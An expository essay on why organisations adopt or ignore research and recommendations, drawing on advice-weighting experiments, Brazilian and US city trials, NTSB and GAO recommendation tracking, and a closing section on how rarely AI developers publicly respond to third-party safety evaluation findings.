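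People also tend to blame someone else. *Research ends with publication*, a study of health policy in Ethiopia, reports the views of both researchers and policymakers. The 13 organisations that produced research thought that policymakers had limited capacity to use evidence and that there were too few channels for reaching them. Policymakers were not particularly worried about their own capacity. They most often complained that researchers had failed to communicate their findings, and added that nobody had involved them in the research. The two explanations could both be right.

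Survey respondents sometimes mention politics. In *Use of health systems evidence by policymakers in eastern mediterranean countries*, 69 of 446 answers about barriers cited lack of funding, 62 cited lack of relevant research, and 49 cited overriding political forces. Those who cited politics could have been thinking of their ministers rather than themselves.

Reports of "what policymakers say" can also be misleading because many of the views come from researchers. In the 2014 review, researchers or people with academic affiliations wrote 137 of the reports, while three had policymakers as authors. In studies that included both groups, researchers often outnumbered officials. Nearly all the results about policymakers' skills and attitudes were based on perceptions, half of them from researchers. Guerrero-Torres, Ismail and colleagues (2025) therefore set out to collect policymakers' own views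 in *Enablers and barriers for policymaker engagement in health research*. Elected politicians are even harder to reach. *What Little We Know* (2026), a review of American education policy, found very few empirical studies of how politicians themselves, rather than their professional staff, use research.

Studies also define "use" differently, which can change their results. Cousins and Leithwood ranked relevance fourth when use meant support for a decision, but tied for last when it meant learning something. The user's personal characteristics rose from eleventh to a tie for fourth. Many of the experiments measured neither kind of use. They asked people whether they agreed with a made-up evaluator's recommendations, so they could not distinguish someone who thought carefully about a report and then rejected its advice from someone who ignored it. In *Definitions of Evaluation Use and Misuse,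 Evaluation Influence, and Factors Affecting Use*, Alkin and King (2017) argued that a thorough definition has to cover, among other things, what prompted the use and who the user was.

Even if officials answer honestly and share a definition, the number of times they mention an obstacle doesn't show how much it matters. Suppose the ambulance service commissions 100 studies. Sixty arrive late, but the managers can usually wait, so lateness stops only three from being used. Ten would take money from a powerful department, which blocks nine. A survey about obstacles would record lateness six times as often as the department's opposition, although the opposition blocked three times as many studies. Oliver and colleagues acknowledged that they had counted mentions without weighting them, and that this made it difficult to say how much each factor mattered.

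A good argument for surveys is that some kinds of use happen only in people's heads. If a clinic director reads a study and starts thinking differently about why patients miss appointments, there may be no memo or vote to show it, and only she can report the change. Counting only concrete applications among Weiss's mental health officials would have missed most of those who said they used research.

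There is a strong argument for asking officials directly, but it applies better to some questions than others. Officials can say whether they read a study, understood it and found it convincing. It helps to ask for an example, as Weiss and her colleagues did, because it is easier to claim a general respect for research than to invent a plausible case. Officials are less reliable about where their ideas came from. If Weiss was right that research influences people's thinking without their noticing, their answers will miss some of that influence, and they may credit a study with an idea they already had. They can also be wrong about what would persuade them, and researchers who have measured what officials adopt have sometimes found that it contradicts the reasons officials give.

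## Experiments on who adopts advice

An experimenter can test what persuades people, rather than ask them, by giving a finding to some at random, withholding it from others, and comparing what the two groups later believe or do. If the groups are large enough, the finding probably caused any lasting difference between them.

### How far people move towards advice

The simplest experiments measure only beliefs. In 2000 the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published laboratory studies in which people estimated the dates of historical events, saw someone else's estimate, and could then revise their own. Researchers usually express the response as a weight of advice:

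weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an ambulance manager thinks crews lose 10 minutes per trip queuing outside hospitals. Reviewers tell her it is 30, and she revises her estimate to 16. Her weight of advice is (16 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10), or 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she had ignored the reviewers, and a weight of 1 would mean she had adopted their figure.

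The average weight given to advice in these experiments is often around 0.3, even when the adviser is about as accurate as the recipient. Yaniv and Kleinberger attributed this to people knowing the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. They also found that advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how much the adviser knows. Suppose the manager's errors and the adviser's are independent and average out to zero. The manager's errors have a variance of 1 and the adviser's a variance of *v*. If she gives the advice a weight of *w*, her expected squared error is

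(1 − *w*)² + *w*²*v*

With an equally good adviser (*v* = 1), this comes to 1 if she ignores the advice, 0.5 if she splits the difference and 0.58 if her weight is 0.3. She therefore gets most of the benefit of a second opinion despite undervaluing it. But if the adviser's errors are typically half the size of hers (*v* = 1/4), the best weight is 0.8, which gives an error of 0.2, compared with 0.51 at a weight of 0.3. Underweighting advice therefore adds much more error when it comes from a specialist than when it comes from a fellow amateur.

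Different responses to advice can produce the same average weight. A mean of 0.3 could come from ten people who each moved three-tenths of the way towards the advice, or from three who accepted it completely and seven who ignored it. Researchers also cannot calculate the weight when the advice matches the first estimate, so the measure misses advice that only makes people more confident.

### Brazilian officials and the price of a finding

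Unlike laboratory participants guessing dates, public officials have voters and budgets to consider. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) put similar questions to 764 officials, about half of them mayors, from 579 Brazilian municipalities. At conferences in 2017 and 2018, the officials used tablets to predict how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's test scores in their own municipality. They were then offered the result of one of four real evaluations, described only by its location and sample size, which ranged from 123 in Michigan to 4,667 across the United States.

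Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and named the most they would give up to see the result. The computer then drew a number at random. Anyone whose limit was high enough gave up only the number of tickets drawn, even if their limit was much higher, so nobody gained by understating their interest. The number was usually zero, so the researchers could also see how less interested officials reacted to the result.

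On average the officials offered 45 tickets, which the researchers valued at about $36, and 99% offered at least one. They offered about 9% more for a large study than for a small one, but no more for a study from Colombia or Jamaica than for an American one. These offers are some evidence that politicians want research. But the tickets were a gift, and a mayor might be less willing to spend the municipality's own money.

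The officials gave the first result an average weight of about 0.37, close to the laboratory figure, but their responses varied widely. Of the officials, 28% did not change their answers, 43% moved part of the way towards the result, 13% overshot it and 15% moved away from it. Some of this variation is probably due to rounding, because the tablet accepted answers only in fairly coarse steps. Almost everyone had been willing to pay for a result, including most of those who then ignored it, so officials can apparently want a finding without being ready to believe it.

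By a textbook standard, the officials also paid too little attention to sample size. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the ratio of the weight on a study to the weight on an official's prior belief should be *P* ÷ *S*, where *P* is the variance of the prior belief and *S* is the variance of the study's estimate. *S* is inversely proportional to sample size, so the ratio should rise in proportion to sample size. The Colombian study was 10.9 times as large as the Jamaican one, but its ratio was only 1.8 times as high.

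For example, an official who gave the Jamaican result a weight of 0.3 should have given the Colombian one about 0.82. The ratio that Hjort and colleagues observed implies a weight of about 0.44. But a large sample does not make a Colombian programme more like a Brazilian one, so an official who doubted that foreign results applied at home had good reason to respond less than the formula suggests.

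The evidence on good and bad news is mixed. The economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied about 400 people at the workshops and headquarters of two development banks, asking them about cash transfers and school meals. Hjort and colleagues report that these people responded more strongly to good news than to bad. This could make people too optimistic even if the studies they read were unbiased. Suppose someone expects a benefit of 20 and is equally likely to read a study that reports 30 or one that reports 10. If she gives good news a weight of 0.6 and bad news 0.3, she moves up by 6 or down by 3, so her estimate rises by 1.5 on average even though the studies average 20.

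In Brazil, officials gave nearly equal weight to good and bad news, though the margin of error allows for a weight on good news up to about 0.15 higher. They were also no more receptive to results that pushed them further in the direction they already leaned. By contrast, most older research on evaluation use had found that people accept what they expect to hear. The results may differ because the officials in Brazil were reading about programmes in other places, so a disappointing result did not embarrass anyone they knew.

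### From belief to policy

The second Brazilian experiment measured what municipalities did. In late 2016 the National Confederation of Municipalities held a convention for newly elected mayors. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 of those attending to invite to a 45-minute session. The presenter explained that letters reminding people to pay their taxes were cheap and had worked well in randomised trials. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder had raised compliance by 10%, and one adding that most people paid on time had raised it by 20%. The mayors also received a short written summary.

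Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. Others may have preferred to meet fellow politicians or go to another session, and some never received the invitation because their contact details were out of date. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached someone in 81% of them.

Mayors who attend a session like this may be keener on reform than those who stay away, so comparing the two would be misleading. The researchers instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and adjusted for attendance:

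effect of attending = difference in adoption ÷ share of invited mayors who attended

By this method, attending raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7%. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the plausible range is about 0 to 21 points. The invitation would have raised adoption by only about 4 points, since most of the invited mayors did not come. An organisation that wants to spread a finding can probably expect an effect closer to 4 points.

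The mayors may have responded to the evidence, or they may just have learned that other places sent reminders. The first explanation has some support. In municipalities whose mayors attended, later estimates of the letters' effect were about 20% closer to the figure from the session, and both mayors' and tax officials' estimates improved. But a plain recommendation might have worked equally well. To test this, the researchers would have needed another group of mayors who received only the recommendation.

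The researchers had also dealt with several common obstacles beforehand. They had asked 60 mayors what they wanted to know, and raising tax revenue was a common concern. The mayors already trusted the confederation that organised the convention, and the letters were easy to send. The experiment therefore shows the effect information can have when people want it and trust its source, but not how much demand or trust contributed.

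### Cities that did not use their own results

The Brazilian mayors heard about trials in other places. A government might be expected to act more readily on a trial of its own letters with its own residents. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team between 2015 and 2019. The team tests "nudges", which are small changes in how governments word or present things. In one trial, people with unpaid traffic fines received the city's usual letter or a simpler version.

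The conditions were very favourable. City departments had chosen to take part, helped design the changes, and settled legal and political objections before each trial began. They paid the costs of running the trial but not for the advice. On average, the nudges raised the target outcome, such as the share of people paying, by 1.9 percentage points from a base of about 15%.

In March 2021, the researchers began asking the departments what they had sent since the trials. Getting an answer for every trial took a year and an average of four exchanges per department. Cities had adopted a tested nudge after 20 of the 73 trials (27%), including cases where they later stopped using it.

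The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Cities adopted nudges in 30% of the trials with a statistically significant improvement, meaning one too large to be easily explained by chance, and in 25% of the others. They adopted nudges in 38% of the third of trials with the largest effects and 17% of the third with the smallest, but with so few trials this difference could be due to chance.

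Whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial was a much better predictor of adoption. Cities adopted the nudge in 67% of cases when they had, compared with 12% when the communication was new. The researchers had asked 118 people, including academics and staff of similar nudge teams, to predict this difference. Their average prediction was 11 percentage points, compared with the actual 55.

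The percentages that DellaVigna and colleagues published imply the following numbers of adoptions.

| | No significant improvement | Significant improvement | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| City already sent the communication | 5 of 11 | 9 of 10 | 14 of 21 |
| Communication was new | 5 of 29 | 1 of 23 | 6 of 52 |

The evidence seems to have mattered a good deal to adoption when the city already had a letter, but a clear success did not make adoption more likely when the letter was new. Cities did not continue two new communications that had raised the outcome by more than 20 points. The numbers are small, but comparing all successful trials with all unsuccessful ones would have hidden this pattern.

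The most likely explanation is routine. A department that sends a tax notice every January already has an address list, a budget and someone whose job is to send it, so changing the wording takes very little effort. If the notice was created only for the trial, someone has to decide to send it again and find the time. Cities that failed to adopt a new communication had generally sent nothing rather than a different version.

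DellaVigna and colleagues found that the difference was about the same for emails, which suggests that postage was not the obstacle. Nor did it shrink when they compared trials within the same city, as it should have if the explanation were that some cities were better run, although only ten cities had run both kinds of trial. However, nobody had decided at random which letters would be new. The existing ones were more likely to be about collecting money, for example, and a department presumably keeps sending letters that it considers important. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for the policy area and several other features, but some unmeasured factor may still account for part of it.

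The trouble started after staff had received the results, when using them required work that was not part of anyone's job. Distrust and disputed scope do not explain the outcome well, because the departments had invited the advisers in and agreed on the question. Staff also seem to have understood the answer. In 14 of the 15 cases in which they said years later that they remembered the results, they remembered them correctly.

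City staff gave a similar account. DellaVigna and colleagues asked those responsible for 25 successful but unadopted trials, along with 45 other city officials, what would help most. Both groups ranked priority from decision-makers first, ahead of money, staff and training, and rated stronger evidence and reminders least helpful. One respondent explained that when a manager does not expect evaluation work from an employee, "it falls off their priority list". This is a narrower capacity problem than a general shortage of staff, since a manager might solve it by assigning the task to an existing employee.

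A less charitable explanation is that cities mainly wanted to run the trials. In *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, Collins offers what he calls a cynical view, that running trials with a nudge team looks exciting and scientific while putting the results into practice does not. On this view, some of the trials were closer to symbolic use. This fits the new communications fairly well, but it does not explain why cities adopted nine of the ten successful changes to letters they were already sending. Each of the two explanations could be true of different departments.

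The low adoption rate also understates what the cities learned. In 22% of cases, they used a similar nudge for something else or ran further trials of their own. One department stopped texting people about court hearings but began sending similarly worded texts about citations. This wider use was more common after statistically significant results, but no more common where the letter had already existed. The 22% figure is rough because it depends on what staff happened to mention, but it suggests that evidence can influence a department even when it stops using the original letter.

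Data from other settings show some signs of the same pattern. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session was more persuasive in municipalities that already sent reminder letters, though a different model fitted the data about as well. They also cite research on 41 innovations funded by the American aid agency USAID, in which those using an existing distribution network were three times as likely to reach a large scale. Using an existing network may also have been cheaper, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of existing routines.

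### Practices that lapse

Adoption can also be temporary. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile firms in India. The consultants introduced 38 standard practices for quality control, inventory, staff, sales and other areas. The comparison plants received only a short diagnosis of their problems. In the first year, productivity rose by 17% in the plants that adopted the practices, because they made fewer mistakes, worked more efficiently and held less stock. Within three years, the firms had also opened more plants.

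Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners had not already adopted these profitable practices mainly because they lacked information. The researchers reported that many firms had not known the practices existed or had not appreciated what they could do. Competition had not forced the badly managed firms to close, partly because the owners of better-managed firms had too little time to expand. Ignorance of the practices is a form of unclear demand, since owners were unlikely to ask for advice about practices they had not heard of.

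Some of the researchers returned nine years after the experiment and reported in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) that the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. At a constant rate, that would be a loss of about 7% of the remaining practices each year, which someone visiting after a year might not have noticed. But the treated plants were still much better managed than the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study.

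Two of the most common explanations for dropping a practice were that the manager had left and that the directors had too little time. Staff departures may also have mattered in the American cities, which adopted 33% of nudges when a staff member who had worked on the trial was still there and 19% when all of them had gone, although that difference could be chance. In both the plants and the cities, the advice seems to have depended on particular people remembering why it mattered. The Pentagon's analysts similarly lost influence after McNamara left.

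A firm may have good reasons to drop a practice. For instance, a factory that changes its products might no longer need a particular stock record. Bloom and colleagues' result is still a reason not to judge uptake from an early visit.

### When advice leaves someone worse off

Nearly all the advice in these experiments was cheap to follow, and very little of it threatened anyone. Mayors could send reminder letters without closing a department, and clerks could change a paragraph without losing their jobs. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how people respond when following the advice would hurt them.

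In an experiment with football makers in Pakistan, David Atkin and colleagues gave some firms a new way of cutting artificial leather that wasted less of it. About 14% of the 132 firms in the study adopted the method, by DellaVigna and colleagues' measure. Cutters were usually paid a fixed amount per piece, and the new method slowed them down at first, so they would lose money while their employers saved it. Some workers resisted, and even misled the owners about how well the method worked. In some of the firms, the researchers then offered two workers about a month's earnings if they demonstrated the method in front of the owner. Adoption rose in those firms.

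This is good evidence that a conflict of interest can block a sound recommendation, because the researchers changed the workers' incentives but not the method. It also shows that a firm's owner may never learn the real reason for a refusal. But the payment was small enough for an employer to afford. Compensating an AI company for delaying a product would cost much more, and it would be much harder to offer a commander something he valued as much as his bombers.

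Advice that threatens a product or a campaign may also fail for different reasons. The American cities forgot about successful letters because no senior person paid attention. A recommendation to delay a product gets plenty of attention from senior people, some of whom may fight it. Routine probably matters less in the decision itself, but it could matter later if the organisation accepts the advice and has to keep following it.

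The cities' 27% adoption rate is still a useful benchmark for harder cases. If organisations often fail to act on advice they asked for, helped to produce and did not dispute, an outsider whose unwelcome report gets no response should not assume that someone suppressed it. A written refusal would be better evidence of opposition.

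## Audit and accident bodies that track their recommendations

The American cities let successful letters lapse largely because nobody was responsible for continuing them. Two US federal bodies try to prevent this by keeping public lists of their recommendations and asking recipients for updates until each one is closed. GAO audits agencies for Congress, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious accidents on roads, railways, ships and pipelines. Federal law requires many recipients to reply, but neither body can make them do what it recommends. The Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* describes a GAO recommendation as a "formal suggestion".

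### From recommendation to closure

The NTSB sends each recommendation to whoever it thinks is best able to act, which may be a regulator, a manufacturer or a trade union. It can send recommendations before an investigation ends. Many go to the Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and other safety regulators. The NTSB was part of that department until Congress made it independent in 1974.

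The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), saying whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of it. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses, and the NTSB must publish it. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. The NTSB asks companies and other recipients to meet the same deadlines but does not require them to.

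NTSB staff assess the recipient's reply, and the board's members decide the recommendation's status. They leave it open while the recipient carries out an acceptable plan, which usually takes several years, and ask for an update at least once a year. They may also leave it open after an unacceptable reply if they think the recipient might reconsider. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* lists several ways to close a recommendation.

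| Final status | What happened |
|---|---|
| Acceptable action | The recipient did what the NTSB recommended, met the same goal in another way, or did more |
| Unacceptable action | The recipient disagreed, acted too slowly or never replied |
| Reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the NTSB to drop the recommendation, or was already complying |
| Superseded | A newer recommendation replaced it |
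| No longer applicable | Events made it pointless |

The "reconsidered" status is useful because it accounts for bad recommendations and stops the NTSB from taking credit for something the recipient was already doing.

Before GAO issues a recommendation, the agency comments on a draft of the report. Under the U.S. Code, the final report must include any written comments and explain any significant changes GAO made because of them. The head of the agency then has 180 days to tell GAO and several congressional committees what the agency has done or plans to do. The agency also sends a statement to the committees that control its funding. GAO staff follow up until they can close the recommendation.

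The U.S. *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act* (2019) also requires agencies to report on outstanding recommendations with their annual budget requests, giving a timetable for those they are adopting and a justification for those they have rejected. But GAO's 2023 review, *Audit Recommendations*, found that only 16 of 24 agencies generally followed the rules for submitting these reports. The Department of Agriculture once produced a 75-page list that gave neither implementation details nor reasons for refusals, according to *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*, an article by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government.

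### Two quick acceptances and two long waits

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. On 7 March, long before it finished investigating, the NTSB made two urgent recommendations to the FAA because one helicopter route passed too close to aircraft using one of the runways. The Secretary of Transportation acted immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The FAA had already restricted helicopters near the airport within days of the crash, so the recommendations probably helped make that restriction permanent.

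The NTSB finished the investigation in January 2026 and issued 50 recommendations. Six months later its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, complained that many serious safety gaps were no closer to being fixed. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026), she insisted that recipients had to implement all 50 to prevent another such accident. An agency's quick response to an urgent recommendation is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat the rest.

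In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA bring all commercial air tours under one set of national standards and end an exception that let some operators fly under looser rules. The FAA pointed to a 2024 rule that required commercial air tour operators to have a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks. It was also writing guidance for inspectors, and considered the matter dealt with. The NTSB answered that a safety management system was no substitute for common standards and that the exception remained in place. In 2025 it closed the recommendation and classed the FAA's response as unacceptable because the FAA did not intend to do more.

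Anyone can read the two sides' reasons and see that they disagree about whether one safety measure can replace another. It is harder to tell whether the FAA had other reasons. The cost of the change to tour operators may have mattered, for example, but the published summary does not mention it.

GAO got agreement much faster in 2026, after finding that four agencies had not fully met new requirements for reviewing their own progress. It recommended that all four document a proper process and that the State Department hold a review that year. All four had agreed by the time GAO published *Government Performance Management*, but the report notes that the State Department would not confirm any plan to hold the review. A count of accepted recommendations would include the State Department's agreement even if it never held the review.

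In January 2008 GAO recommended that Congress require closer financial scrutiny of Medicaid demonstrations, which let states try new ways of running the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress did so in July 2025, more than 17 years later, and GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) lists this among 11 recommendations that Congress had recently addressed in full. GAO's advice may not have been the cause, since legislators by then had other reasons to look for savings in Medicaid.

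### What the official rates count

The latest rates are high, but they measure different things.

| Recommendations | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB, since 1967 | Implemented, as a share of more than 13,000 closed | 82% |
| NTSB, closed in 2025 | Acceptable closures, as a share of acceptable and unacceptable ones | 113 of 125 (90%) |
| GAO, to all federal agencies | Implemented by January 2026, as a share of those issued five years earlier | 77% |
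| GAO, on duplication and costs, since 2011 | Fully addressed by March 2026 | 1,538 of 2,148 (72%) |

The 77% figure comes from an article by the news service Legis1 about NASA's lack of progress on four recommendations that GAO had marked as priorities. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) also gives 77% for its work on duplication, but this includes 124 recommendations that Congress or agencies had only partly addressed. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives different totals for 2025, with 67 acceptable closures and nine unacceptable. Both NTSB sources describe the same counting rule, so the rule does not explain the difference.

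The NTSB counts each recommendation it issues once, however many organisations receive it, but counts closures separately for each recipient. Dividing a year's closures by the number of recommendations issued is therefore misleading. The NTSB issued 131 recommendations in 2025, or 302 if each recipient is counted separately.

The NTSB's 82% excludes recommendations that are still open. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports 1,143 of these in September 2025. Counting them as not yet implemented would lower the rate to about 75%. Some are new, but others have been refused by their recipients and are still being pursued by the NTSB. The federal highway safety regulator closed five recommendations acceptably in 2025 and none unacceptably, but at the end of the year it had another 62 open with replies that the NTSB considered unacceptable. The Department of Transportation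 and the Coast Guard together had 197 such recommendations.

A lifetime rate also hides recent changes. An old AVweb article, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, gave a success rate of almost 82% when the NTSB had issued about 12,100 recommendations. The NTSB has since issued over 3,000 more, and the rate is still 82%. But even if recipients had refused every recommendation the NTSB closed in 2025, the lifetime rate would have fallen by only about one percentage point.

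Replacing an old recommendation can hide a delay too. NTSB (2019) reported that it had closed a 2004 railroad recommendation because a new one superseded it. The new one was still open, so anyone who looked only at its date would have missed the 15-year wait. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that superseded recommendations and unacceptable closures together made up nearly 25% of the recommendations the NTSB had sent to the FAA since 2000. This figure may overstate refusals, because the NTSB can replace a recommendation simply to improve it.

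### Choosing the advice and judging the result

Auditors who want a high rate can avoid recommending anything that an agency is likely to refuse. If the ambulance reviewers had predicted and left out the four recommendations the service refused, the acceptance rate would have risen from 80% to 100%, though the service would have done nothing differently. GAO has some incentive to do this because it measures its own performance by its implementation rate, and it can find out what an agency dislikes during the comment period.

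The obligation to explain significant changes to a draft offers some protection, though it cannot reveal a recommendation that the auditors never wrote down. The NTSB has classed many replies to its recommendations as unacceptable, which is better evidence that it does not recommend only what it expects to get. It had raised the problem with air tours before 2019 and recommended a remedy again. GAO has not avoided difficult advice either. According to FEDweek's report on a GAO review, the Defense Department had implemented only 26% of 68 high-priority recommendations, a lower share than for its recommendations as a whole. Some of the 68 may have been too recent to complete.

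Agencies also supply much of the evidence that they have acted on a recommendation, but this matters less when another body decides whether that evidence is good enough. In 2021 the NTSB recommended that the FAA alert its inspectors to the risks when an airline goes through a major change, such as a merger or high staff turnover. The FAA replied that it had told all its employees about the accident behind the recommendation, and considered its work complete. The NTSB found that the FAA had sent this message before the recommendation was made, and that the message did not mention the guidance on those risks. It closed the recommendation and classed the FAA's response as unacceptable.

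A recipient can carry out a recommendation in full and still leave the problem unsolved, especially when the recommendation requires very little. After a ship's anchor damaged an oil pipeline off California in 2021, the NTSB recommended that the pipeline regulator publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. The regulator published it in March 2025, and the NTSB counted the recommendation as adopted, but no company had to change anything. A county in Ohio updated its emergency plan after a train carrying hazardous materials derailed there. The NTSB said the county agency had fully implemented the NTSB's recommendation, but acknowledged that the agency had no legal power to make the emergency services follow the plan.

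An older GAO guide for auditors warned that "acceptance of a recommendation does not ensure results", and that a recommendation might fail if it did not correct the basic cause of a problem. The NTSB says its results are hard to measure. Homendy wrote in its annual report that the agency measures success by accidents that do not happen.

The counts may also understate the influence of these bodies. In 2025 the NTSB recorded 356 "safety actions", most of them changes that organisations made without a formal recommendation. For example, after a streetcar derailed in the Boston area, investigators could not tell why the operator had failed to stop, because the streetcar had no camera. They explained the benefits of cameras to the transit authority, which began installing them on every streetcar. If organisations often make the easy changes during an investigation, the formal recommendations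 will be harder to carry out than the average change, and a refusal rate based on them will overstate how often organisations refuse to change. However, the NTSB's definition also allows for safety actions that began independently of its investigations, so the investigations may not have prompted all 356.

### Tracking what happens afterwards

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reports to the bank's board rather than its managers, but it cannot compel the managers to follow its advice. For years the managers drew up an action plan for each recommendation, and both they and the evaluators rated how much of the plan the bank had carried out. Since a reform in 2020, the managers have instead written an account of progress towards the outcomes the recommendations were meant to achieve, and the evaluators check it.

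This makes it harder for managers to get credit for completing a plan that did no good. It also makes it harder to tell whether a recommendation made the difference, because outcomes depend on governments, economies and other things outside the bank's control. The change made the conversation more useful, but the bank no longer has a simple adoption rate that outsiders can compare from one year to the next.

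The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, closes a recommendation when it has evidence of appropriate action, much as the NTSB does. It also periodically surveys recipients to find out whether they are still following major recommendations that it closed earlier, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Statuses*. Practices can lapse, as they did in the Indian textile plants, so these surveys could change a body's success rate considerably.

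### A duty to reply without a duty to comply

A duty to reply is most useful when demand for a finding is unclear. The department owes the NTSB an answer even if nobody at the FAA asked a question, and the deadline makes someone responsible for writing it. The department also has to choose between adopting and refusing the recommendation, so senior staff are less likely to overlook it. It can still delay after replying, but the NTSB will keep asking.

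The duty to respond to recommendations has a limited effect on distrust. Published reasons let each side check the other's claims, and a recipient with a good argument can get a recommendation withdrawn. But an agency that thinks its auditors are incompetent can meet every deadline without changing its opinion of them.

The law partly settles disputes over scope in advance. It gives the NTSB the right to advise the Secretary of Transportation, who cannot refuse to answer on the grounds that an outsider should not have raised the subject. The Secretary can still argue that the department should decide the remedy. RAND's analysts had no comparable legal protection when they studied New York's police.

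Agencies may still refuse recommendations because of cost or conflicting interests. Publishing a refusal may embarrass an agency, and Congress can pass a law requiring it to act. If neither concerns the agency much, it can respond every year and still refuse.

There is a good argument for leaving the final decision with the recipient. The NTSB investigates accidents, but a regulator may have to weigh its recommendations against costs and risks that played no part in those accidents. If recipients had to comply, the NTSB's mistakes would also do more harm, and it might become more cautious about what it recommended.

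It is uncertain how much the duty to reply raises uptake. Congress has no such duty to GAO, and FedManager's *GAO* reports that nearly a quarter of the more than 1,150 recommendations GAO had made to Congress since 2000 were unresolved in April 2026. Agencies had not implemented a similar share after five years, but Congress had up to 26 years, and passing a law is harder than revising a manual. Manufacturers also sometimes act without a legal duty to reply. De Havilland Canada rewrote its maintenance instructions after a seaplane crash killed ten people in 2022, and the NTSB closed three recommendations to the company in April 2026. A fair test would compare similar recommendations sent to organisations with and without the duty, but these published totals do not allow that.

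## How often AI developers respond in public to outside findings

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the NTSB's public list, so anyone who wants a response rate has to compile one from evaluators' reports and companies' announcements. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler (Belfer Center, Harvard, November 2026), reviews 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It looks for public evidence that a company or a government acted on them.

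### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that also met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Those with a specific, proportionate public response from the company | 25 |

The researchers used developers' own published safety frameworks to judge what might be a hazard. This makes it harder for a company to say that the subject was never its concern.

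A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly credited the finding. Of the 179 findings, 154 (86.0%) had no such response. This figure leaves out the other 941 findings and anything the companies did without saying so, so it does not show that companies ignore 86% of what evaluators tell them.

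The researchers also found little evidence that governments acted on the findings. They documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action. Some of the other 39 may have been conceptual use.

### Quiet fixes, and findings that needed none

A developer might fix a fault without announcing it. It may not want to tell attackers which trick used to work, or the repair may go into the next model with so many other changes that nobody could fairly credit one report. Outsiders don't know whether developers quietly dealt with a few of the 154 unanswered findings or nearly all of them. If they dealt with 65, they would have acted on just over half of the 179 findings in total.

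Other findings may not have needed a response. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht describes how people react when evaluators report that a model does something alarming under certain conditions. People who were already worried notice that the model can do it, while sceptics notice that the evaluators set up the conditions, so both can conclude that the result supports their view.

Developers have doubts about outside tests. OpenAI wrote in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations had treated models like chatbots, so the company may well give some older results little weight. Evaluators share part of this worry. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean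 much outside the test setting.

But developers are partly responsible for the weakness of these tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. A developer can therefore find an evaluation unconvincing because of restrictions it imposed itself.

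Findings that needed no answer are unlikely to explain most of the 86%. Companies would have publicly answered half of the findings that deserved an answer only if 129 of the 154 unanswered ones deserved none. That is hard to believe of findings selected for significant risk, although the researchers selected them. Casper co-wrote both *Frontier AI Auditing* and the paper by Charnock and colleagues, which argue for deeper outside access. This doesn't make the count wrong, but it would be useful for a team with no position on the subject to repeat it.

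Developers may also have had too little time to respond to some findings. The latest reports date from August 2026, only three months before the study came out, and GAO's figures for the Department of Defense showed how much including recent advice can lower a rate. Several evaluators may have reported much the same weakness in different models. If a developer cannot yet fix that weakness, it could account for many unanswered findings.

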